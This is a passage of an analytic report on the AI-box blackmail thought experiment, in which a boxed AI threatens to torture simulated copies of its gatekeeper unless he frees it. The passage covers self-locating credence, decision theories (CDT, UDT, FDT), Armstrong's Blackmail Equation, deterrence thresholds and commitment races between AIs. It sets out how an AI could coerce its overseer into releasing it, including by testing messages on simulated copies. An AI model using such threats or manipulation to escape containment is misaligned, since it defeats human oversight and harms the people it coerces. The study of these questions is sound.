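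He suggests representing such ignorance by a range of probabilities. Being Dr. Evil and being Dup could have the same range, perhaps 20% to 80% or even 0% to 100%. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving either a credence of 50%.

Weatherson also uses this idea against the coma step. Jane knows that Mack picked a horse in a six-horse race by rolling a fair die, and she knows nothing about the horses. At first she assigns a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed on two. Then she hears that Mack has won. The die landed on two only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was, so her precise 1/6 becomes uncertain too. In the same way, Al's precise 10% becomes uncertain when he learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al.

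Builes replies that any particular range is as arbitrary as any particular number, since there is no reason to choose 20% to 80% over 25% to 75%. Only the full range from 0% to 100% avoids this problem. But on the usual way of comparing ranges, someone who adopted that range wouldn't count as more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Dr. Evil.

Even if Weatherson is right about belief, Dr. Evil has no good reason to ignore the threat of torture when he can't say whether his chance of being tortured is 1% or 99%. He surrenders if he judges each option by the worst probability in that range, but he may surrender or refuse if he allows himself any option that is best on some probability in the range.

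Weatherson also objects that the principle leads to incoherence. In one of his cases, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg in invisible ink. He also makes them immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and writes the number of wipes on the right leg. The principle then gives conflicting probabilities that Morgan's left number is at least as large as her right number. If her left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are small enough, so the probability is 0, and the same holds for any other left number. But if her right number is 68, all but 68 of the possible left numbers are large enough, so the probability is 1, and the same holds for any other right number.

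In another case, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise, he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him and rolls once for both. If that roll is a six, he tortures both. If not, he releases them and makes two duplicates of each. He goes on like this until he tortures someone. Each Odysseus faces one roll of a fair die, which suggests his chance of torture is 1 in 6. But whenever Dr. Evil stops, he has tortured more than half of all the Odysseuses so far: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven and so on. By the indifference principle, the chance should be above 1 in 2.

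Builes would accept that probability behaves strangely when there are infinitely many people, but he also offers a version of the principle that applies only to worlds with finitely many. That version handles Morgan's case. It doesn't obviously handle Odysseus's, where the conflict comes from groups of finite size, although that case does need a process that could go on forever. A computer in a box can't make infinitely many copies or run an endless series of rounds, so neither puzzle gives Dave much reason to doubt the figure of 1 in 3,000,001.

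### A bias against being deceived

The latest proposal for escaping the conclusion is to favor the possibility that you are not deceived. Under the indifference principle, you can't believe both that millions of simulated people have exactly your evidence and that you are probably the ordinary one. Dogramaci and colleagues point out an odd result for someone who holds to the principle and is sure of not being in a vat. If humanity began developing technology for keeping people in vats with false experiences, and everything suggested that it would soon work, that person might have to conclude that the technology would fail or that humanity would end first.

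They therefore examine a rule that gives deceived people less weight than undeceived people in the same world. One motive for the rule is that you can't inquire into anything unless you trust that you aren't massively deceived. That might entitle you to trust that you aren't deceived, but it gives you no reason to think other people aren't.

The bias would have to be very strong to help Dave. Let *d* be the weight of a deceived person relative to an undeceived one. If Dave believes that the *N* copies exist, his credence that he is the original becomes 1/(1 + *dN*). In their examples *d* is 0.1, which would raise his credence only to 1 in 300,001. For him to be even 50% confident that he is the original, *d* would have to be one three-millionth.

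The bias also causes trouble in another of their cases, where a fair coin tossed at the end of today decides whether a person born tomorrow will be deceived. A simple version of the rule makes today's person about 65% confident that the coin will land heads, though another version avoids this. It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. If you press a button that shines red light on a white wall, you see a red wall, but you aren't deceived. A copy of Dave who has read the AI's message and takes it seriously may not be deceived in the relevant sense either, in which case the bias wouldn't apply to him.

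### "No copies exist yet, so I am not one"

The commenter who took the AI's future tense as proof that he was the original overlooked that a copy would read the same words. A copy who argues this way starts from a false premise, since he is a copy, but nothing he can see or remember shows him that. If 3,000,001 Daves reason this way, only the original is right.

O'Leary makes the same mistake if he decides that it must be 1:00 because he hasn't woken up before. Elga explains in a note that you can reasonably trust a memory in one respect and not in another. If you had received a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear, you could be sure that somebody once held such a bear, but not that you did. Similarly, Dave can trust that the AI sent this message to the gatekeeper before making any copies, but he can't infer that he is that gatekeeper.

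Some philosophers would say that the original has better evidence than the copy. Weatherson mentions the view that your evidence includes facts about your surroundings, such as the fact that you have hands. A brain in a vat with the same experiences would lack that evidence. On this view, the Dave outside may know that he is sitting at a real terminal. But a copy would be just as confident that he knew this, so Dave can't use it to tell whether he is the original.

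Whether past and future people exist might matter too, since Builes argues that the indifference principle covers everyone who exists in the whole of reality. If they do exist, Dave should count the later copies along with the original. If only the present exists, as presentists believe, the principle doesn't determine how to divide credence between people at different times. A presentist Dave who thought it equally likely to be the earlier time, with one original, or the later time, with all the copies, would be 50% confident that he was the original, however many copies there were. He could also be much more confident than that. But O'Leary could then be as confident as he liked that it was 1:00, which seems hard to accept.

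The timing argument is partly right. In Armstrong's version the AI makes the copies only if the original refuses, whereas the PDF had already made Dup. If Dave is sure he will agree, he should think that no copies will ever exist and that he is outside the box, where the AI can't hurt him. If he cares only about himself, he then has no reason to agree. But if he is sure he will refuse, and believes the AI, he should think he is almost certainly a copy, which gives him a strong reason to agree. A selfish Dave who follows CDT might therefore never settle on an answer. The problem disappears if the AI has already made the copies, as Wei Dai suggested, because their number then doesn't depend on what Dave decides.

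### What a copy can achieve by choosing

If the AI has already made 3 million copies and will do what it says, what Dave should do depends on what he cares about as well as on what he believes. None of the philosophers above compares a selfish Dave with an impartial one, so the comparison below is original analysis.

A simulated Dave who presses "release" does not free the AI, and his choice affects only whether the AI tortures him. The original Dave's choice may decide what happens to the world, but the AI cannot torture him while it is still in the box. Dup and Dr. Evil differ in the same way, since Dup's battlestation is a replica and only Dr. Evil can call off the attack on Earth.

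Take a Dave who cares only about himself and follows CDT. Suppose he has 40 years left to live, that a free AI would certainly kill him, and that he thinks a year of torture is no worse than losing a year of life. Let *c* be his credence that he is a copy. Refusing costs him a thousand years if he is a copy, and releasing the AI costs him 40 years if he is the original. He should press "release" if

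*c* × 1,000 > (1 − *c*) × 40,

which is true when *c* is more than about 4%. If torture is worse than he supposes, the threshold is even lower.

Whether he is a copy matters a great deal to this Dave, but the exact formula for the probability doesn't, because he would press the button at Dr. Evil's 50% just as he would at 99.99997%. A bias against being deceived would lead him to refuse only if he gave each copy less than about one 75-millionth of the original's weight. If he is a halfer, he can safely refuse as long as he thinks the copies have less than about a 4% chance of existing. Otherwise all 3,000,001 Daves press "release", including the original, who was never in danger of torture and has the only working button.

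Suppose Dave cares about everyone equally and chooses one policy for every instance of himself, as in UDT. If they all refuse, the AI tortures 3 million people, and if they all agree, it goes free. These outcomes don't depend on which Dave he is, so his credence that he is a copy makes no difference, and he only has to compare the total harm. This is the comparison from the previous section with three times as many copies. Assuming release would certainly kill everyone now alive, he should agree only if a year of torture is at least as bad as about 93 lost years of life. The AI's question about whether he is outside the box gives him no additional reason to release it.

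An impartial Dave who follows CDT is a less obvious case. He considers only what his own button does. Let *T* be the harm of torturing one copy and *H* the expected harm of releasing the AI. If he is a copy, agreeing prevents *T*, and if he is the original, agreeing causes *H*. With the credences from the indifference principle, he should agree if

*N*/(*N* + 1) × *T* > 1/(*N* + 1) × *H*,

which is true when *N* × *T* > *H*. That is the total again, so he makes the same choice as the Dave who picks a policy. If he were certain that he was the original, he would refuse however many copies the AI had made, because he would think that his own button could do nothing for them.

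This fits Adlam's (2024) argument in *Against Self-Location* that when you act on credences about which of several identical people you are, those credences simply encode your practical goals. In one of Nick Bostrom's thought experiments, prisoners wonder which cell they are in, and he recommends certain credences because 90% of the prisoners would win their bets by following them. That is a good reason if the aim is for as many prisoners as possible to win. Similarly, a credence of 1/(*N* + 1) suits Dave if he wants to do as well as possible for everyone his decision affects. Adlam goes further, arguing that any credences consistent with the laws of probability are rational in a case like Dr. Evil's, because once you know all the physical facts about both people, there is no further fact about which one you are.

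Her view is harder to apply to the selfish Dave. He wants to spare himself, but he can't turn that into a goal about the man outside or the copies until he decides how likely he is to be each of them. If no answer is more rational than another, he can reasonably stay certain that he is outside and refuse, or think that he is a copy and let the AI out.

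## Committing to a threat and committing to refuse it

So far Dave has taken the AI's threat as given and asked only how to respond. But the AI chose to make the threat, and might not have done so if it had expected him to refuse. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments under Armstrong's story, writing that he always presses the reset button in situations like this one and so will never find himself in one.

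### The reset reply

Yudkowsky explained that he meant the reset to deter the threat, rather than to stop the AI before it could torture anyone. Resetting the AI harms it, and any AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he would reset it, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat or carrying it out. A plan to switch the machine off in time would fail if the AI had already simulated the decision and tortured the copies, as Wei Dai suggested.

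The AI has to predict its gatekeeper very accurately for the copies to match him, and the better it predicts him, the surer it is that the threat will fail. But the policy protects only people who have it. One commenter imagined the AI apologizing to wedrifid, who had promised to respond with thermite, and asking him to send Dave back in. Another pointed out that the AI could aim its threat at simulated people who closely resemble Yudkowsky, in large numbers, but don't press reset. He would know that he wasn't one of them, but he might still care what happened to them.

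Another commenter noted that an AI that can run millions of copies of its gatekeeper could also find out by trial and error exactly what to say to him. The AI would send Dave whichever message had worked best on the copies, so it isn't enough for him to be sure that he would refuse the three messages in Armstrong's story. He needs to be someone who would refuse every message the AI could come up with.

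Yudkowsky thought the right general policy was to ignore threats and respond to offers, which requires some way of telling the two apart. He couldn't yet derive this policy, because it relied on parts of TDT and UDT that nobody had worked out.

### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Once Dave has refused, torturing his copies gains the AI nothing. One commenter thought it absurd that the AI would spend its limited processing time on this when it could be planning its next attempt to escape. If Dave expects the AI to reason this way, he can ignore the threat. The AI therefore needs to precommit to following through, and Dave has to know that it has done so.

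The AI could try to prove that it has made a precommitment, perhaps by showing Dave its code. Wei Dai doubted that a human could trust such a proof, and noted that a human could refuse to look at it. He also wondered why anyone, human or AI, would bother to verify an opponent's precommitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one.

Someone answered that the AI has already precommitted to carry out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. Wei Dai replied that he would inspect the code if he believed that, but asked how he would have come to believe it rather than the opposite. The second commitment needs verifying as much as the first, and he has the same reason not to verify it.

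The puzzle is less serious if Dave knows the AI is honest. An honest AI that says it will torture the copies must at least expect to do so, and Dave has already read the message.

The AI might also carry out its threat to make other threats more credible. One commenter suggested that other AIs with the same goals could simulate the situation and torture Dave's copies on behalf of an AI he had switched off. A blackmailer with many victims has a similar motive, because exposing one frightens the rest. But the other AIs have this motive only if future gatekeepers will hear about the torture or predict it.

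An agent running UDT wouldn't need a special mechanism to commit to a threat, since it would carry out a failed threat if that policy had looked profitable beforehand. But a gatekeeper running UDT could refuse for the same reason, and it isn't obvious which of them should back down.

### The Baron and the Countess

Armstrong's model in *The Blackmail Equation* is about an affair between Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude. The Baron can reveal the affair, in which case they would each lose 100 units of utility. The Countess can pay him 10 units of hush money. The first number in each cell is the Baron's payoff and the second is the Countess's.

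| | She pays | She doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair costs the Baron 100 whatever she does, so without a commitment he would stay silent and she would have no reason to pay. Armstrong lets him commit to a tactic, which is a rule for responding to her choice. There are four of them:

| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Result |
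|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |

The Baron does best with blackmail, so he commits to it and the Countess pays.

To choose a tactic, the Baron has to predict the Countess, who has to predict him, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. He avoids this by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that she will know he has adopted it. If both are computer programs, the Baron's program reads hers, runs it once for each of the four tactics and picks the tactic with the best result. The Countess's program runs his until it produces a tactic, then treats that tactic as fixed and chooses her best reply.

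Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a *superior epistemic vantage*. The Baron chooses among rules that depend on what the Countess does, while she takes his rule as fixed and chooses only whether to pay. They can't both be in this position, because each would have to be right that the other treats his or her choice as fixed.

A third person can be in this position toward the Baron. Armstrong gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who threatens to shoot the Baron if he adopts blackmail or blabbermouth but says the other two tactics are fine.

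Armstrong at first wrote that the Countess could not plausibly gain a superior vantage point. Yudkowsky objected that the workshop had not concluded this. He argued that a Countess designed in one way is open to blackmail, but a different Countess could refuse to pay no matter what the Baron did, and if his program then failed to finish running, that would be his problem. Armstrong revised the post. Another commenter complained that the model assumes away the hardest part, which is how anyone credibly commits to something they would clearly rather not do.

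### How likely refusal has to be

In Armstrong's model, the Countess is certain to pay, so it doesn't matter how much the Baron would suffer by carrying out his threat. Armstrong notes that the Baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace and boil himself in tar. The Baron's suffering matters as soon as there is some chance that she will refuse. Armstrong didn't work out how large that chance has to be, so the derivation below is original.

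Suppose the Countess refuses with probability *q*, and the Baron's threat is binding. He gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she refuses, compared with getting 0 if he never threatens her. The threat is worth making only if

(1 − *q*) × 10 − *q* × 100 > 0,

which is true when *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. In general, if the threatener gains *G* when the victim gives in and loses *c* when the victim refuses, a threat pays only if

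*q* < *G* / (*G* + *c*).

The Countess therefore doesn't have to be brave enough to refuse every time. If the Baron knows that she would refuse one time in ten, he leaves her alone and never tests her resolve.

The boxed AI is much harder to deter, because torturing copies costs it only some computing time. The numbers for the AI in this table are made up, with freedom worth 100 units more to it than staying in the box:

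| Threatener | Gain if the victim gives in | Cost if the victim refuses | The threat pays if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Baron | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| The Baron, adding horrors that bring his loss to a million | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| The AI, if Dave only refuses | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| The AI, if Dave also resets it and it had little to lose | 100 | 10.1 | 91% |
| The AI, if Dave also resets it and it had a lot to lose | 100 | 100.1 | 50% |

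If Dave only says no, the AI should make the threat even when it thinks there is a 99% chance he will refuse. Resetting the AI helps because it raises *c*. It also deters bluffs, because the AI loses as much from a reset whether or not it was bluffing. Refusal alone can't deter them. An AI that doesn't intend to torture anyone loses nothing when Dave refuses, so *c* is zero and the bluff is worth trying as long as there is any chance he will fall for it.

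But the threat of a reset deters the AI only if it has something to lose. If it expects its owners to switch it off next week anyway, it may lose very little by being reset today. The important word in Yudkowsky's reply is then "always". A gatekeeper who is certain to refuse deters any AI that knows this and would be even slightly worse off for making the threat, but one who is only very likely to refuse may not.

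### A threatener that can simulate its victim first

In the formula, *q* can describe either a single person who refuses some of the time or the threatener's uncertainty about which kind of person it faces. Simulation makes an important difference in the second case.

Suppose 60% of countesses always refuse and 40% always pay, and the Baron can't tell which kind he is facing. If he makes a threat, he loses 56 units on average (40% of 10 minus 60% of 100). So he threatens nobody, and the countesses who would refuse also protect those who would pay. Now suppose he can first run an accurate simulation of the countess, at a cost of *s* units. He threatens her only if the simulated countess pays, so he gains 4 − *s* on average. If *s* is less than 4, only the countesses who would refuse are still safe.

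This supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to simulate him would leave him alone, but it undermines any hope Dave had that the AI would take him for someone like Yudkowsky. If the Countess instead decides by tossing a coin that the simulation can't predict, the Baron is as uncertain as he was before, and she can again deter him by refusing slightly more than one time in eleven.

The computer scientists Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another. They found that simulation can help both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one doesn't trust the other, but that in some games it leaves both worse off.

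### Whether anyone can commit first

Under *The Blackmail Equation*, the commenter FAWS asked what stops the Countess from having already precommitted never to respond to blackmail. Another commenter answered that whoever precommits first wins. If the Baron has already committed to his threat, she gains nothing by committing later, because he will reveal the affair anyway. If she has already committed and he knows it, he won't make the threat. A reader of Armstrong's original story took this reasoning further, arguing that anyone who ever expects to blackmail somebody should publicly commit now to ignore all commitments to refuse.

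Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the forum, objected that no agent commits "first". He argued that an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including how it will react to hearing about someone else's commitments. The agent can work out its strategy and tell others about it, but neither creates the strategy. In his view, what people call making a precommitment is telling others about a strategy the agent already has.

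Others replied that agents change. A program can rewrite itself, and FAWS pointed out that a person may lack the nerve for a drastic plan at one moment and have committed to it five minutes later. Nesov answered that the original program is still the interesting one, since it determined whether the rewriting would happen. One participant concluded that whenever you wish you had committed earlier to doing something, you should just do it.

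Nesov seems right that the order of events on a clock doesn't decide who wins, and FAWS largely agreed. Asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed its coin a thousand years ago, before anyone could have committed to paying, FAWS said that only the time of learning about it mattered. But two standing facts can still clash. Suppose the Baron either threatens only people who would pay, or threatens everybody and always follows through. With Armstrong's payoffs, the results are:

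| | She pays if threatened | She always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens only people who would pay | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| He threatens everybody | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

She does best by refusing against the first kind of Baron and by paying against the second. If she always refuses, he does best to be the first kind, but if she pays, he loses nothing by being the second. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which he leaves her alone and one in which she pays him, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. If each insists on their preferred outcome, they both lose 100.

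FAWS suggested a more careful policy for the Countess. She would give in only to blackmailers who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. The second condition is meant to stop the Baron from making himself a reckless blackmailer to exploit her. To apply it, she has to know his history as well as his present tactic, and Dave would struggle to find out through a text terminal why an AI is reckless.

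### Mechanical Blackmail

Functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT and UDT, is the best-known attempt to make refusal a general rule. As in TDT, you choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats as a fixed mathematical function.

One of their examples is Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly, and runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

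Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because their only remaining options are to lose $1,000 or $1,000,000. A follower of FDT reasons that if her decision function's output were "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted this and never run the program. So she refuses, and the blackmailer, who predicts this, doesn't send her a letter. Before the blackmailer made her prediction, followers of CDT would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT don't need one, because they always act as they would have precommitted to act.

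FDT doesn't recommend refusing every threat, however. Suppose the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. If this happens with a probability of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the follower of FDT refuses, even with the letter in her hand. The break-even point is 0.1%, and above it she pays. (The paper's example of an error rate at which she pays is 0.011%, which looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

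More generally, if the loss from giving in is *P*, the threatened harm is *D*, and people who give in are always threatened, the victim should refuse when the chance of a refuser being threatened anyway is below *P*/*D*. For the Countess this is 10%. Dave needs the rule only if he thinks the torture would be worse than letting the AI out, since otherwise he should refuse anyway. Suppose the AI threatens 3 million copies with a thousand years of torture each, release would kill everyone now alive, and he thinks a year of torture is as bad as 1,000 lost years of life. Then *P* is 280 billion lost years of life and *D* is equivalent to 3 trillion, so he should be a refuser if the AI would threaten refusers less than about 9% of the time.

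FDT's case for refusing depends on that percentage, which Mechanical Blackmail stipulates is tiny. Like the Baron in the top row of the last table, the blackmailer threatens only people she thinks will pay. If a blackmailer threatens everybody, refusing has no effect on whether the letter comes, and FDT's reason for refusing disappears. The example shows how to deal with a blackmailer who already responds to incentives, but not how to make a blackmailer respond to them.

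Mechanical Blackmail also differs from a case in which CDT gives the right answer and EDT doesn't. You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether it's true. She sends you a letter if and only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumor is false and you will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or it is true and you won't. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has an earlier version about an AI that plays the stock market, in which the letter writer is a researcher with access to its source code. The nastier version of Armstrong's threat, in which the AI tortures simulated beings whatever they choose, exploits the same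 weakness in EDT.

### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his criticisms of a paper on FDT, which he had refereed for a journal that rejected it. He asks you to imagine that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and that you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. He doesn't see how this is relevant, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

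He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. He also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT are ruined. Followers of FDT do better only if you also count the letters they never received. Schwarz grants that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build could sensibly count this way, but he argues that even the engineer should avoid FDT if somebody punishes agents for using it.

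Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this last point. They accept that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes people for following it, and they claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what you do and not on how you decide. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely.

Schwarz also complains that FDT is incomplete. To evaluate refusing, a follower of FDT who would in fact pay has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't. This is like supposing that a false arithmetical statement is true, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from that. The FDT paper doesn't explain how to work out what would follow in the intended sense, and this omission matters in practice. If Dave's decision function output "refuse", a perfect copy's would too, but it is much harder to say what a rather inaccurate copy would do, or an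 AI that had only a rough idea of how Dave thinks.

His alternative is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A man who would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than submit will refuse, so blackmailers will leave him alone, and this requires no new theory of rational choice. Likewise, it makes no difference to a boxed AI whether its gatekeeper would destroy it because of his decision theory or because of his temper. But the victim must value his pride more than what he loses by refusing. For the Countess, that loss is 90 units. Dave's AI can keep adding copies until the threatened loss outweighs any fixed amount of pride, so Dave's pride would have to grow with the threat.

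### If the reader of the letter is the simulation

A defender of FDT on LessWrong answered Schwarz by questioning who "you" are in the story. To predict what a victim will do, the blackmailer has to imagine or simulate the victim reading the letter. The person reading it may therefore be only a hypothetical version of you, and probably is if you are someone who refuses.

If the blackmailer's prediction involves a conscious copy, CDT can support either paying or refusing (this argument is original to this report). Suppose a follower of CDT cares about the real victim's money even if he is the simulation. If he expects to pay, he thinks both the simulation and the real victim will read the letter. Refusing would cost $1,000,000 if he is the real victim, so he pays. If he expects to refuse, he thinks the real victim will never get a letter, so he must be the simulation. Paying would then only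 cause the real victim to get one, so he refuses. Either expectation confirms itself, and CDT alone doesn't determine which he should start with.

So CDT can support Yudkowsky's policy without being modified, provided the gatekeeper is already confident that he will follow it. This doesn't help against Schwarz's blackmailer if she predicts people from their reputations or diaries, because her targets would then have no reason to think they were simulations.

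### Commitment races

In 2019 the argument about who commits first returned as a worry about real AI systems. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, even if someone set them up maliciously. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputations. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching.

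He uses "first" to mean first in the agents' reasoning, not first by the clock, which is close to what Nesov had said nine years earlier. Each agent gradually learns about the others while making its own choices, and it gives way to any commitments it knows of when it chooses. It therefore wants to commit before it has thought much about the others, which is when it is most likely to commit to something foolish.

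In his main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose the AIs can share 10 units of a resource, they get nothing if they fail to agree, and the second AI can't use more than 5 units. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their shares, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 for the first AI and 5 for the second, so the first gets 6.67 and the second gets 3.33. If each believes in the solution that favors it, they will demand 11.67 units between them,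 and each will see the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo thinks AIs may be worse than people in this respect. Few people can bind themselves for life on a whim, but an AI could do it by altering its code, and others could verify the change more easily than they can read a human's mind. When he first learned about updatelessness, he says, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything. He wasn't sure the problem was big, though he later added that it had stood the test of time.

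Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He considered an ultimatum game with $10 to divide. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing otherwise, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have been better, and committing earlier doesn't help.

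This is the deterrence threshold again. Compared with asking for $5, the bully gains $1 if Yudkowsky gives in and loses $5 if he refuses, so *G*/(*G* + *c*) is 1/6, and Yudkowsky refuses slightly more often than that. The same policy would also make the war between the two AIs less destructive. If the second AI thinks 5 units is a fair share for the first, it can accept a demand for 6.67 with a probability just under 75%. They then waste the resource about a quarter of the time instead of fighting forever. But this assumes that a refusal destroys only the 10 units, whereas a threatener with millions of copies to torture can make refusals far worse for the victim.

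Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle such cases well. He was less sure that people would build AIs like that, since an expert asked today for an account of rationality would offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory. Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

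Another participant objected that bullies can reason in the same way as their victims. A bully may expect to lose bargaining power if it compromises whenever it meets resistance, and so adopt a fixed rule of never compromising. Kokotajlo conceded part of this. If you never give in to threats, nobody can profit by threatening you, but some agents may still carry out their threats, and you would then be very unhappy even though nobody had exploited you. He remained fairly optimistic, partly because human societies manage to limit such threats. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Armstrong's Archduke protects the Countess in the same way, but Dave has nobody to protect him once he is alone with the AI.

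The problem was still open in 2025. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from that April, argued that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and argued instead for a weaker claim, that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposal might still prevent the overlap from escalating into a disaster.

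Some researchers now put more effort into limiting the damage when commitments clash than into deciding who should win. They study *safe Pareto improvements*, arrangements made in advance that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. For example, the Baron and the Countess might agree beforehand that if he ever has to carry out his threat, he will reveal the affair only to her brother. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

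## Telling blackmail from trade

Yudkowsky couldn't yet derive the policy of ignoring all blackmail but responding to offers of positive-sum trades, which leave both sides better off. A commenter on Armstrong's story recalled a whiteboard on which somebody had written that the Singularity Institute "does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

A person can follow this policy by trusting his sense of when somebody is threatening him, but an AI needs a test it can apply. If the test counts too little as blackmail, the AI will pay people who threaten it. If it counts too much, the AI will turn down good trades, perhaps treating any shopkeeper who refuses to lower his prices as an extortionist. (Strictly, blackmail is extortion by threatening to reveal information. LessWrong writers used the word for extortion of every kind, over the objections of some readers.)

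### Torture that has already started

In reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter posed a hard case in which an AI creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop permanently in exchange for something. The commenter argued that under TDT or UDT, your answer should depend on why the AI started. You should refuse if it did so to extract a concession from you, but accept if it tortures beings because it enjoys doing so, since its offer then makes both of you better off.

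Blackmail and trade can involve the same suffering and the same demand, so you can't tell them apart from the offer alone. You have to know what the AI would have done if it had expected nothing from you, and an extortionist has an obvious reason to pretend to be a sadist who would have caused the suffering anyway.

A victim who always refuses has some evidence about whether he is facing blackmail or a trade, but it disappears if he acts on it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the AIs he might meet are sadists, who torture regardless of what they expect him to do. Another 10% are extortionists, who torture only if they expect him to pay, and who wrongly expect this of a refuser 1% of the time. The refuser then has a 1% chance of seeing torture from a sadist and a 0.1% chance of seeing it from an extortionist. If he sees torture, the AI is about 91% likely to be a sadist, so its offer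 looks like a real trade. But if he would accept for that reason, the extortionists can expect him to pay, so they all torture too, and the probability that he is dealing with a sadist falls to about 9%.

He therefore needs one policy for both kinds of AI. Let *P* be the price and *D* the harm if the torture continues. He pays *P* in 11% of cases if his policy is to pay, and *D* occurs in 1.1% of cases if his policy is to refuse. Ignoring any suffering before he pays, he should pay if *P* is less than a tenth of *D*. So for a low enough price, he should pay even though ten out of every eleven AIs that collect it are blackmailers, which departs from Yudkowsky's rule.

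The commenter also worried about mistakes. A victim who mistakes a sadist for an extortionist leaves a billion beings to suffer when he could have freed them by giving in. An AI that wrongly expects its victim to give in may start torturing and then be stuck with its threat. The commenter wondered whether the victim could escape such a deadlock by using a more conventional decision theory one time in 10,000. That is too rare to encourage many blackmailers, but it wouldn't help the beings much either, since they would wait 27 years on average if the AI repeated its offer every day.

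### The default

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov, who had argued that no agent commits "first", tried to work out what "blackmail" means. People have an idea of a default, roughly what happens if the other party does nothing. In blackmail, someone else's decision leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, and one of them is better for him. In ordinary bargaining, the deal is better for you than the default.

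The history of the word provides an example. As the political theorist Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, explains, "blackmail" once meant the tribute that people on the English side of the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids, often in cattle or labor. If the chieftain was protecting them from other marauders, he was selling an ordinary service. Suppose a farmer has 100 cattle, a raid would take 60 of them, and the chieftain wants 10:

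| Who would carry out the raid | Cattle if the chieftain does nothing | If the farmer pays | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other marauders | 40 | 90 (a gain of 50) | 40 (no change) |
| The chieftain's own men | 100 | 90 (a loss of 10) | 40 (a loss of 60) |

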